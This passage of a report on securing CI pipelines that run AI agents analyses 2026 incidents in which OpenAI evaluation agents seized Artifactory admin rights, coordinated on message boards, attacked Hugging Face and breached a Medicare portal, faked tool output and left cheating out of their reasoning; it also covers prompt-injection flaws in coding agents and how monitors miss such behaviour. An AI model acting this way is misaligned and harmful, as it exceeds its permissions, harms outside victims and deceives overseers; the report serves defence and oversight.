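Scripts then apply the changes within fixed limits. By default, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows one new issue and one comment per run. Pull requests are drafts by default, and the agent can't override the maintainers' choice. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* adds that the framework refuses changes to package manifests, agent instruction files and the workflow folder unless a maintainer permits them. This improves on a simple split because it stops an agent from quietly rewriting the next agent's instructions. For reviews, GitHub recommends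 allowing only comments, as in the library's design.

Maintainers can also configure the framework in ways that remove much of this protection. One option, which GitHub labels experimental, automatically merges pull requests that pass certain checks. Another lets the agent approve workflow runs that are waiting for approval, so an agent could give the approval that GitHub intended to come from a person.

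### Release jobs

A release job should not run an agent, read text from strangers or restore a cache that other jobs can write to. The TanStack attack certainly depended on a shared cache, and the Cline compromise probably did. GitHub gives jobs started by untrusted triggers read-only access to the cache, which helps, but an agent can still write to a cache when a trusted event starts its job. In GitHub's documented sequence for Agentic Workflows, the agent's job restores a cache before the agent runs and saves it afterwards.

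The release job shouldn't hold a stored publishing token either. With identity-based publishing, which uses the OIDC standard, the maintainers tell the package registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives the job a signed statement of its identity. The registry checks the signature and checks that the repository and workflow match, then returns a short-lived credential.

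Any code in a job with permission to request an identity statement can request one, which makes the permission itself valuable to an attacker. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action used stolen identity credentials to get a token that could change code. An agent's job should therefore not have this permission, and even the release process can confine it to a separate publishing job. A build job can produce the package, and the publishing job can upload the finished file without running any of the project's code. If TanStack had worked this way, the malicious code from its cache would not have run in the same job as the publishing credential. But it could still have altered the packages during the build, so the project would also have needed to stop using the shared cache.

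Test and production releases need separate identities, as Adnan Khan advised Cline. If the two have different package names, a registry that supports identity-based publishing can let the nightly workflow publish the test package and only the release workflow publish the production one. An attacker who can rewrite the release workflow could bypass this restriction, so that file needs its own protection.

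A person should approve production releases, preferably at the registry, as with npm's staged packages, because someone with a copied token can bypass an approval step in the project's own workflow, as happened at Cline.

A provenance record helps users check where a package came from. It is a signed statement that lists the package's fingerprint, the version of the source code and the workflow run that built it. Anyone who downloads the package can recalculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the record. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the job signed it, and the signature shows which workflow the job belonged to. A missing record is a clear warning, but only to users who check for one.

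A valid record doesn't prove that the code is safe, since TanStack's malicious packages had valid records. It also doesn't prove that the build's inputs were clean, that a maintainer intended the release, or that a competent reviewer read the change. If malicious code controls the job that creates the record, the record may even be wrong about which source code the package came from.

### One credential for each run

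Suppose 200 agents use the same login for a package store and one starts to attack it. All 200 appear in the log under the same name, so staff can't tell which one is attacking and can only cut off all of them or none. If each run has its own credential, staff can identify the run and cancel its credential while the other 199 continue. OpenAI's agents mostly shared a credential for Artifactory.

Using a new credential for each run also limits theft that takes place over several runs. Anthropic's guide warns against giving Claude a personal access token in workflows that anyone can trigger, because an attacker could recover a token piece by piece if it stays the same between runs. If each injection reveals four characters of a 40-character token, ten runs reveal all of it. If the token changes every run, the attacker gets only pieces of ten different expired tokens. The guide recommends the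 token that GitHub creates for each job, which stops working when the job ends.

Model API keys are harder to separate. The workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested use one key for all their runs, so if that key is suspended, every review stops. A separate key for each repository would at least keep reviews running in the other repositories.

A team can also set separate rules for an agent that has its own identity. In GitHub's execution protections, administrators can specify Copilot as an actor distinct from the people who use it. They could then let Copilot contribute code but not start the workflows that test and publish that code.

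To trace an agent's actions reliably, a team needs a record of which run received which credential, and the agent must not be able to edit that record. Claude Code Action doesn't sign its commits by default, and if a team turns on signing through GitHub, the signature identifies the app but not the run. Agentic Workflows put a hidden marker with the workflow's name in each issue, pull request and comment they create, so that maintainers can find everything a faulty workflow produced. But the marker is ordinary text that anyone could copy, so it is poor evidence that a workflow created the item.

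Separate credentials isolate agents from each other only while the system that issues them is secure. Artifactory was one such system, and it was no longer secure after OpenAI's agents stole its signing key.

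## What can monitoring catch, and how quickly must people act?

If every run has its own credential, staff can cut off one misbehaving agent and leave the others running, but somebody has to notice the misbehavior first. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times in the weeks before their agents broke into Hugging Face, but they never stopped the agents for long.

### Six records of what an agent does

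Several systems record an agent's activity, but none records all of it. Most of the signs in this table appeared in the 2026 incidents.

| Record | An abnormal sign | Why a team may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | A job scans internal machines or contacts a site it has never needed | The agent relays its traffic through an approved service, so the destination looks normal |
| Processes on the runner | A program that should only handle data starts a shell and reads credential files | Builds start shells constantly, so a team may exempt its build tools from the rules |
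| Package-proxy requests | A job requests pages with made-up names or creates directories | A team may watch the proxy only for outages |
| Identity and cloud activity | An account meant for serving packages starts listing secrets or creating administrators | The credential is valid, and a shared login hides which run used it |
| The agent's tool calls | The agent runs commands against a system outside its task | Transcripts are too long for people to read and may contain false output |
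| The agent's written reasoning | The agent writes that a step is out of bounds and then takes it | The agent may not write down why it acts |

Network records are a good place to start monitoring, because an agent can't harm anything outside its own machine without making a connection. AISI once misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to solve, and an agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI said the attempt could have worked if it had built its systems less securely, so their design protected it as well as the alert.

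At OpenAI, the agents' traffic left mostly through Artifactory, which was meant to contact outside sites, so a record of which machine made each connection would have shown little unusual. Artifactory's request log would have been more useful, because by mid-July messages and relayed requests far outnumbered ordinary package downloads in the part of the cache the agents used.

The security vendor Elastic matched each stage of the July attack to detection rules in its own products. It favours rules that detect outcomes, such as access to places where credentials are stored or a connection to an unusual destination. This approach suits agents because they can try hundreds of routes to the same credential. But a release job legitimately reads its publishing token, so a team has to specify in such a rule which jobs are expected to do so.

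SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises monitoring identity records for machine identities (the accounts that programs use) that behave like a very fast and tireless human. An alert of roughly this kind finally led OpenAI to shut down its evaluation.

An agent that takes over a machine may also be able to falsify the records made on it. METR found faked tool output in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All the cases were small tests, and the steps the agents took to fake the output were still visible. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI doesn't count faked output as a change to the log.

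The copy of the message board that METR studied has a similar weakness because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the systems that stored the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out. Agents had also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used them. The safest course is to copy records, as soon as they are made, to a system that no agent's credentials can reach.

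Written reasoning is the only one of these records that can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. But The Next Web reports that models in AISI's tests often left their cheating out of their written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute expected. Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor less accurate. In one simulated test described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an AI monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

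### OpenAI's warnings, from May to July

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed the first message board and caught the agents' forbidden internet access almost as soon as it began. But OpenAI doesn't report that the team alerted the people who handle security incidents, and the forbidden requests resumed in early June.

On 26 June, agents made themselves Artifactory administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for services that respond on a network. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

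OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have been reassured that the alert came from a test. But OpenAI's research network was not part of any agent's task. The responders had found out who was responsible but had not settled whether the behaviour was allowed. A CI team should find that easier to judge, because an agent that reviews code has no reason to scan a network.

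The next alert came on 5 July, after the Artifactory outage. By then the agents had been administrators for almost nine days. Responders found the intrusion and rebuilt the store, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was.

One team in the company had seen the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June. Because this information hadn't reached the leaders, OpenAI treated the July problem mainly as a compromised server. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

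OpenAI's account mentions no alert from then until 19 July, although hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face for part of that time. One likely reason for this failure to detect the attack is that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on its internal coding agents and not on research workloads. OpenAI's network controls produced at least one strong sign when they refused the direct connection on 9 July, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the refusal raised an alert.

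At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests involving Artifactory's accounts. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents stole CI tokens and read the 956 stored secrets (14:43), gained root access to a host machine (15:59) and created an administrator account (16:48). OpenAI says it stopped the runs shortly after investigating the alert, which suggests that much of the delay came before anyone understood the alert.

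Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These failures need different remedies. Better monitoring might have revealed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It would have done little in May and June, when staff already had the important facts and needed someone with the authority to stop the agents who was also willing to do it.

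The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. The last came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI doesn't blame staffing, but a team that leaves agents running over a weekend needs someone on call who can stop them.

### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion by combining several signals, using a language model to separate real problems from everyday noise in its security records. Its responders also had an easier judgement to make than OpenAI's, since nobody had authorised any kind of attack on Hugging Face's production servers.

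Hugging Face did not detect the intrusion especially quickly. The first server disclosed its credentials early on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off the agents' access on Monday. In its disclosure that Thursday, the company said only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It also said that the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and that it had since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which apparently did not reliably happen before.

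AI made more of a difference in the investigation afterwards. Hugging Face ran AI agents over its log of the attack to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the resulting timeline, which groups the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. If the attacker had deleted the logs on the outside sandbox, Hugging Face would have been able to reconstruct much less of the attack.

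Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. METR had the same problem at OpenAI, which then gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Most companies can't expect that kind of help during an incident, so Hugging Face sensibly recommends choosing and testing a model to run in-house beforehand.

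This kind of analysis can be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's model, or roughly $300 for each of 1,300 transcripts, although the transcripts were unusually long and OpenAI provided the credits free. METR also found that its AI analysts often too readily accepted the reasoning of the agents they were studying. Investigators should therefore check an AI-written timeline against network and cloud records, which don't depend on the agent's explanation.

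### The 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since set a 30-minute deadline for its monitoring system to notify security and research staff of anything worrying in agents' reasoning or actions. For the most serious alerts, such as the crossing of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

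The last rule is the most valuable because, when staff are unsure, it requires them to have a good reason to let an evaluation continue. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought it had to stop.

If OpenAI had applied these deadlines to the 19 July alert, then even with each stage taking the full 30 minutes, staff would have paused the evaluation by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

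They would have been less effective against the fastest steps at Hugging Face. The stolen production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first server disclosed them. A response that took an hour would have come too late to keep the credentials off the board, but it would still have come about ten hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

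Stopping the fastest steps requires a check before the agent acts. Codex has an optional mode called auto-review, in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or refers it to the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs that was or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions. An unattended CI job has no user to consult, so the reviewer would have to block any doubtful call.

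Software releases can also go wrong faster than people can respond, as happened at TanStack. At Cline, the altered package stayed available for hours after an outside company's monitoring flagged it. For most projects, waiting an hour for a person to approve a release does little harm.

The pause rule could still fail if staff interpret "false alert" too loosely. The alert of 27 June was accurate, since agents were sweeping the network, but someone could have dismissed it as normal for a hacking test. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The list should help if staff follow it, because they would have to escalate either behaviour even if the evaluation seemed ordinary.

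False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly raises a serious alert about one in every 1,000. At 30 minutes each, the 20 false alerts would take staff ten hours to handle. If the rate were one in 100, false alerts would take 100 hours. Under that much pressure, staff would probably start dismissing alerts too quickly. OpenAI hasn't published its false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge whether its staff can meet the deadlines.

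OpenAI is also building tools to find and halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task, which it had trouble doing in July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all workloads using the main model's family, but it later found another version with little traffic and shut that down on 29 July. Another system, still in development in August, would automatically end an evaluation if the people paged didn't respond promptly, which would be especially useful at times like 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when responses may be slow.

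Stopping the agents doesn't remove the access they have gained, and later agents may pick it up, as they did on 19 July. A software team needs a way to disable every workflow that uses a given agent. It should also revoke those workflows' credentials, check that the old credentials no longer work, and discard any caches the agent could write to.

### Would today's monitoring have given a day's warning?

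OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because hundreds of agents were discussing their plans openly at the same time, which gave a monitor many chances to catch at least one.

But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. It says hindsight also helped it find such behaviour when it reviewed past runs. A monitor designed with the July attack in mind should catch that attack, but this is much weaker evidence that it would catch agents that misbehave in some new way. Outsiders haven't confirmed the claim either, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

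A day's warning might also have been too late for other victims. The first Hugging Face server disclosed its files at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the claim would hold if the page came before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents had broken into the sandbox of Modal's customer about 20 hours before that cutoff. OpenAI doesn't say which activity would have triggered the page. If it was the first message on the new board, on the afternoon of 8 July, staff would have had time to protect Modal's customer as well.

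The claim also covers only paging staff, not how they would have responded. OpenAI's staff had evidence in late May and again on 27 June that agents were breaking the rules, and the agents carried on. An earlier page would have protected Hugging Face only if the person who received it had stopped the evaluation.

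## Who must disclose and fix these failures?

After a misbehaving agent is stopped, someone still has to repair the flaw it used and warn the people it affected. Several organisations usually share these jobs, and it is often unclear which of them must act.

Five parties have some control over a typical CI job that runs an agent. The model provider trains the model to resist planted instructions, as far as it can. The maker of the harness or action chooses the default tools, the files the agent trusts and the check on who may start the agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do both for their own agents. The CI platform supplies the runner, the job's token and the cache, while the repository owner writes the workflow and decides which secrets it gets. Suppliers of shared software, from small libraries to package stores such as Artifactory, are responsible for flaws in their own code.

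These roles overlap. In June, Microsoft described a flaw in Claude Code Action that might let an attacker direct the agent's file-reading tool to sensitive files on the runner. Anthropic controls what the tool may open, GitHub supplies the runner, and the project's workflow determines which secrets are on it.

### A flaw that nobody has to own

NVIDIA's attack on Codex, in which a malicious library planted an instruction file during a build, is a good example of a flaw that each party can regard as somebody else's job. Suppose the same thing happened in an ordinary CI job:

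- The model provider could say that the model obeyed a file the harness had presented as trusted.
- The harness maker could reply that it loads such files by design, and that the attacker was already running code.
- The CI platform could say that the runner only executed what the workflow told it to.
- The repository owner could say that nobody can read every line of every dependency.
- The library's maintainers might be victims themselves, if someone had stolen their publishing token.

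These answers are all reasonable, but together they leave the flaw in place. OpenAI's actual response, that the attack adds little to the risk of a compromised dependency, was close to the harness maker's answer. But OpenAI supplied the model, the harness and the container in that test, so it could change any of them. NVIDIA recommends precautions mostly for users, including pinning dependencies to exact versions, protecting the instruction file and monitoring for unexpected file changes.

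It makes sense for whoever can protect the most projects with one change to act first, regardless of who is to blame. That is usually the harness maker or the platform. When GitHub made the cache read-only for jobs that strangers can trigger, it protected even maintainers who had never heard of cache poisoning. Owners can repair only their own workflows, and Wang and colleagues found that few had added an effective access check.

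Some flaws, though, are the repository owner's responsibility alone. GitHub Security Lab found that PraisonAI, an open-source project, inserted issue text directly into a shell command. The faulty component had the same name as Anthropic's action, but it was a file in PraisonAI's own repository, so Anthropic couldn't have fixed it. The lab reported the flaw on 11 August 2025, and the fix came 127 days later. By that standard, Cline was not unusually slow when it left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks.

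### What the vendors paid and published

Guan received $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub for "Comment and Control". None of the three companies assigned a CVE (a public identification number for a vulnerability) or published an advisory, according to VibecodedThis in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*.

Part of Anthropic's reasoning appears in Guan's write-up, which ThreatCluster reposted. The company rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked one command used in the attack and added security advice to the documentation.

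Anthropic's statement is honest, since no vendor can yet promise that a model will ignore planted text. But it leaves the owner responsible for keeping hostile pull requests away from a tool built to review pull requests. An owner who installed the action months earlier would have had little reason to reread the documentation.

*Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub's default of withholding secrets from forks limited the exposure. A vendor could therefore argue that the most exposed projects had chosen a riskier setup, although some of them needed it to review outsiders' work at all.

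Anthropic handled RyotaK's report more like an ordinary software bug. It fixed the core bypass within four days in January and strengthened the action through the spring, according to The Hacker News (2026). It rated the issues 7.8 and paid a bounty.

The kind of flaw probably explains the difference better than its severity. RyotaK found a mistake in a check that Anthropic wrote, and a normal code change could correct it. The mistake also put at risk the thousands of projects that use the action, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Prompt injection can't be fixed that way, so a vendor can more easily treat it as a known limit of the product.

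### Why pinned versions need advisories

A workflow can call an action by a tag that moves with each release, or it can pin the action to an exact commit. Pinning protects a project if someone hijacks the tags, as happened to Trivy's action in March. But a pinned workflow misses every security fix until someone updates the pin.

Maintainers usually rely on public advisories, which list the affected versions, to learn that they need to update, and scanning tools rely on the same records. If a vendor fixes a flaw without publishing an advisory, projects that follow the moving tag get the fix automatically, while projects that took the more careful approach of pinning a version stay vulnerable without their maintainers knowing.

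Even a published record can come late or contain errors. The security company Tenable (2026) told Anthropic on 12 February that Claude Code Action would start tool servers listed in a stranger's pull request. OSV's CVE entry for what appears to be the same flaw is dated 16 July, about five months later, and lists 1.0.74 as the fixed version. Anthropic had already reached version 1.0.94 by June, so the fix was available at least two weeks before the entry, and probably much longer.

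The two records also disagree about which version contains the fix. Tenable lists 1.0.78, so a project pinned to 1.0.75 would be safe according to OSV but vulnerable according to Tenable. Version 1.0.94 or later is safer because it also contains the fixes for RyotaK's findings.

Vendors have a good reason to delay publishing details, since attackers can also use an advisory to learn where to look. That reason is weaker once a fix is out, and weaker still if attackers already know the method, as they did with some of the misconfigurations RyotaK described.

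### The Medicare portal

Security researchers normally want to tell vendors about the flaws they find. But when a company's own agent breaks into someone else's system, the company may be the only one that knows, and it has reasons to keep quiet.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent had first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. At the portal, it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

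The direct harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held aggregate statistics and no patient histories, and that deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government to the prime minister's office.

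OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The need to check facts is a fair reason to delay a public report, but a weak one for not telling the victim. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Services Australia would then have had another month to secure the portal and preserve its logs.

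The way OpenAI sent the notice caused further delay. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed a mailbox for tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which looks less urgent than a completed break-in. Staff first dealt with the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the mailbox. OpenAI's policy on flaws in other people's software allows it, in some circumstances, to inform national cyber response teams as well. Calling Australia's team would probably have worked better.

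Australia's own monitoring had also missed the intrusion, so the government might never have found out without OpenAI's review. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why the monitoring missed it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

A government task force is considering whether anyone committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Enforcing those laws may be difficult here, because a prosecutor would probably have to show what somebody at OpenAI knew or intended, and nobody seems to have asked the agent to break in.

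### OpenAI's 19 cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June and that the company found or disclosed them months later. OpenAI had added four that week and rated two of them critical. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In the other, an agent looking up public data got into internal systems.

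The count of 19 is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. When OpenAI published the first six cases, it warned that they were individual instances and not a measure of frequency. It also chooses which cases to publish, giving priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its safety assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

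Outsiders found some cases before OpenAI acknowledged them. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby packages, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In another, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI knew about this activity but said it had not disclosed it because it didn't amount to a security incident.

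OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September to make disclosure more regular. A case no longer has to have harmed anyone or form part of a pattern to qualify. Under the procedure Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who want a case published but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

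The remaining track, for complex cases that generally involve third parties, has no fixed deadline. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice, but legal, security or disclosure obligations can delay the details. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the Medicare breach presumably would have too. The deadlines therefore apply mainly to incidents inside OpenAI, and the company does not promise outside victims a disclosure date.

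The framework may still be speeding up the simpler cases. An automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on 6 October, and OpenAI had published the case by the 16th. OpenAI also told Forlini's readers that it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and that it now monitors all of that traffic for misalignment.

OpenAI's reports describe each incident, any harm it caused and how the company discovered it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and deployers also keep information that investigators can request, especially records of the agent's tool use and written reasoning. A software team that runs an agent in CI counts as a deployer. If the team keeps only the agent's final comment, nobody can later work out whether a stranger's text or the agent's own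 plan caused the damage.

### Binding rules and voluntary promises

Few of the rules that apply to these incidents are binding, and most of them concern the model provider.

| Rule or commitment | Status | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, signed by OpenAI | Model providers that sign it |
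| Australian law on computer intrusion | Binding | Anyone who commits the offence |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies |
| Minimum standards for the accord's internal controls | Due by 31 January 2027 | The same six companies |
| Australian AI safety law | Unwritten, planned for 2027 | Not yet decided |

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Fortune (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but the deadlines in days come from the code of practice, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

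The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki, but wouldn't say when. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit the categories of security breach or serious harm. A review agent that leaks one project's token may not fit them either. These reports go to the authorities, so maintainers who need to replace a credential might never see them.

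Fortune reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, does require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

Guidance from national cyber agencies is advisory. In 2023, the US National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, jointly recommended that CI systems use minimal permissions, few long-lived credentials and divided networks. Those measures also limit what an AI agent can do, although the advice predates the common use of agents in CI.

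The White House accord of 29 September addresses agents more directly. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

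The companies have since agreed on deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The companies are responsible for putting them in place, and the accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. One company could therefore count an attempt to get around a package proxy as a failure while another ignores it.

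None of the accord's four layers requires a company to warn an outside victim. The accord also leaves out most of the parties that run a build system. Neither Microsoft, which owns GitHub, nor JFrog has signed it. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
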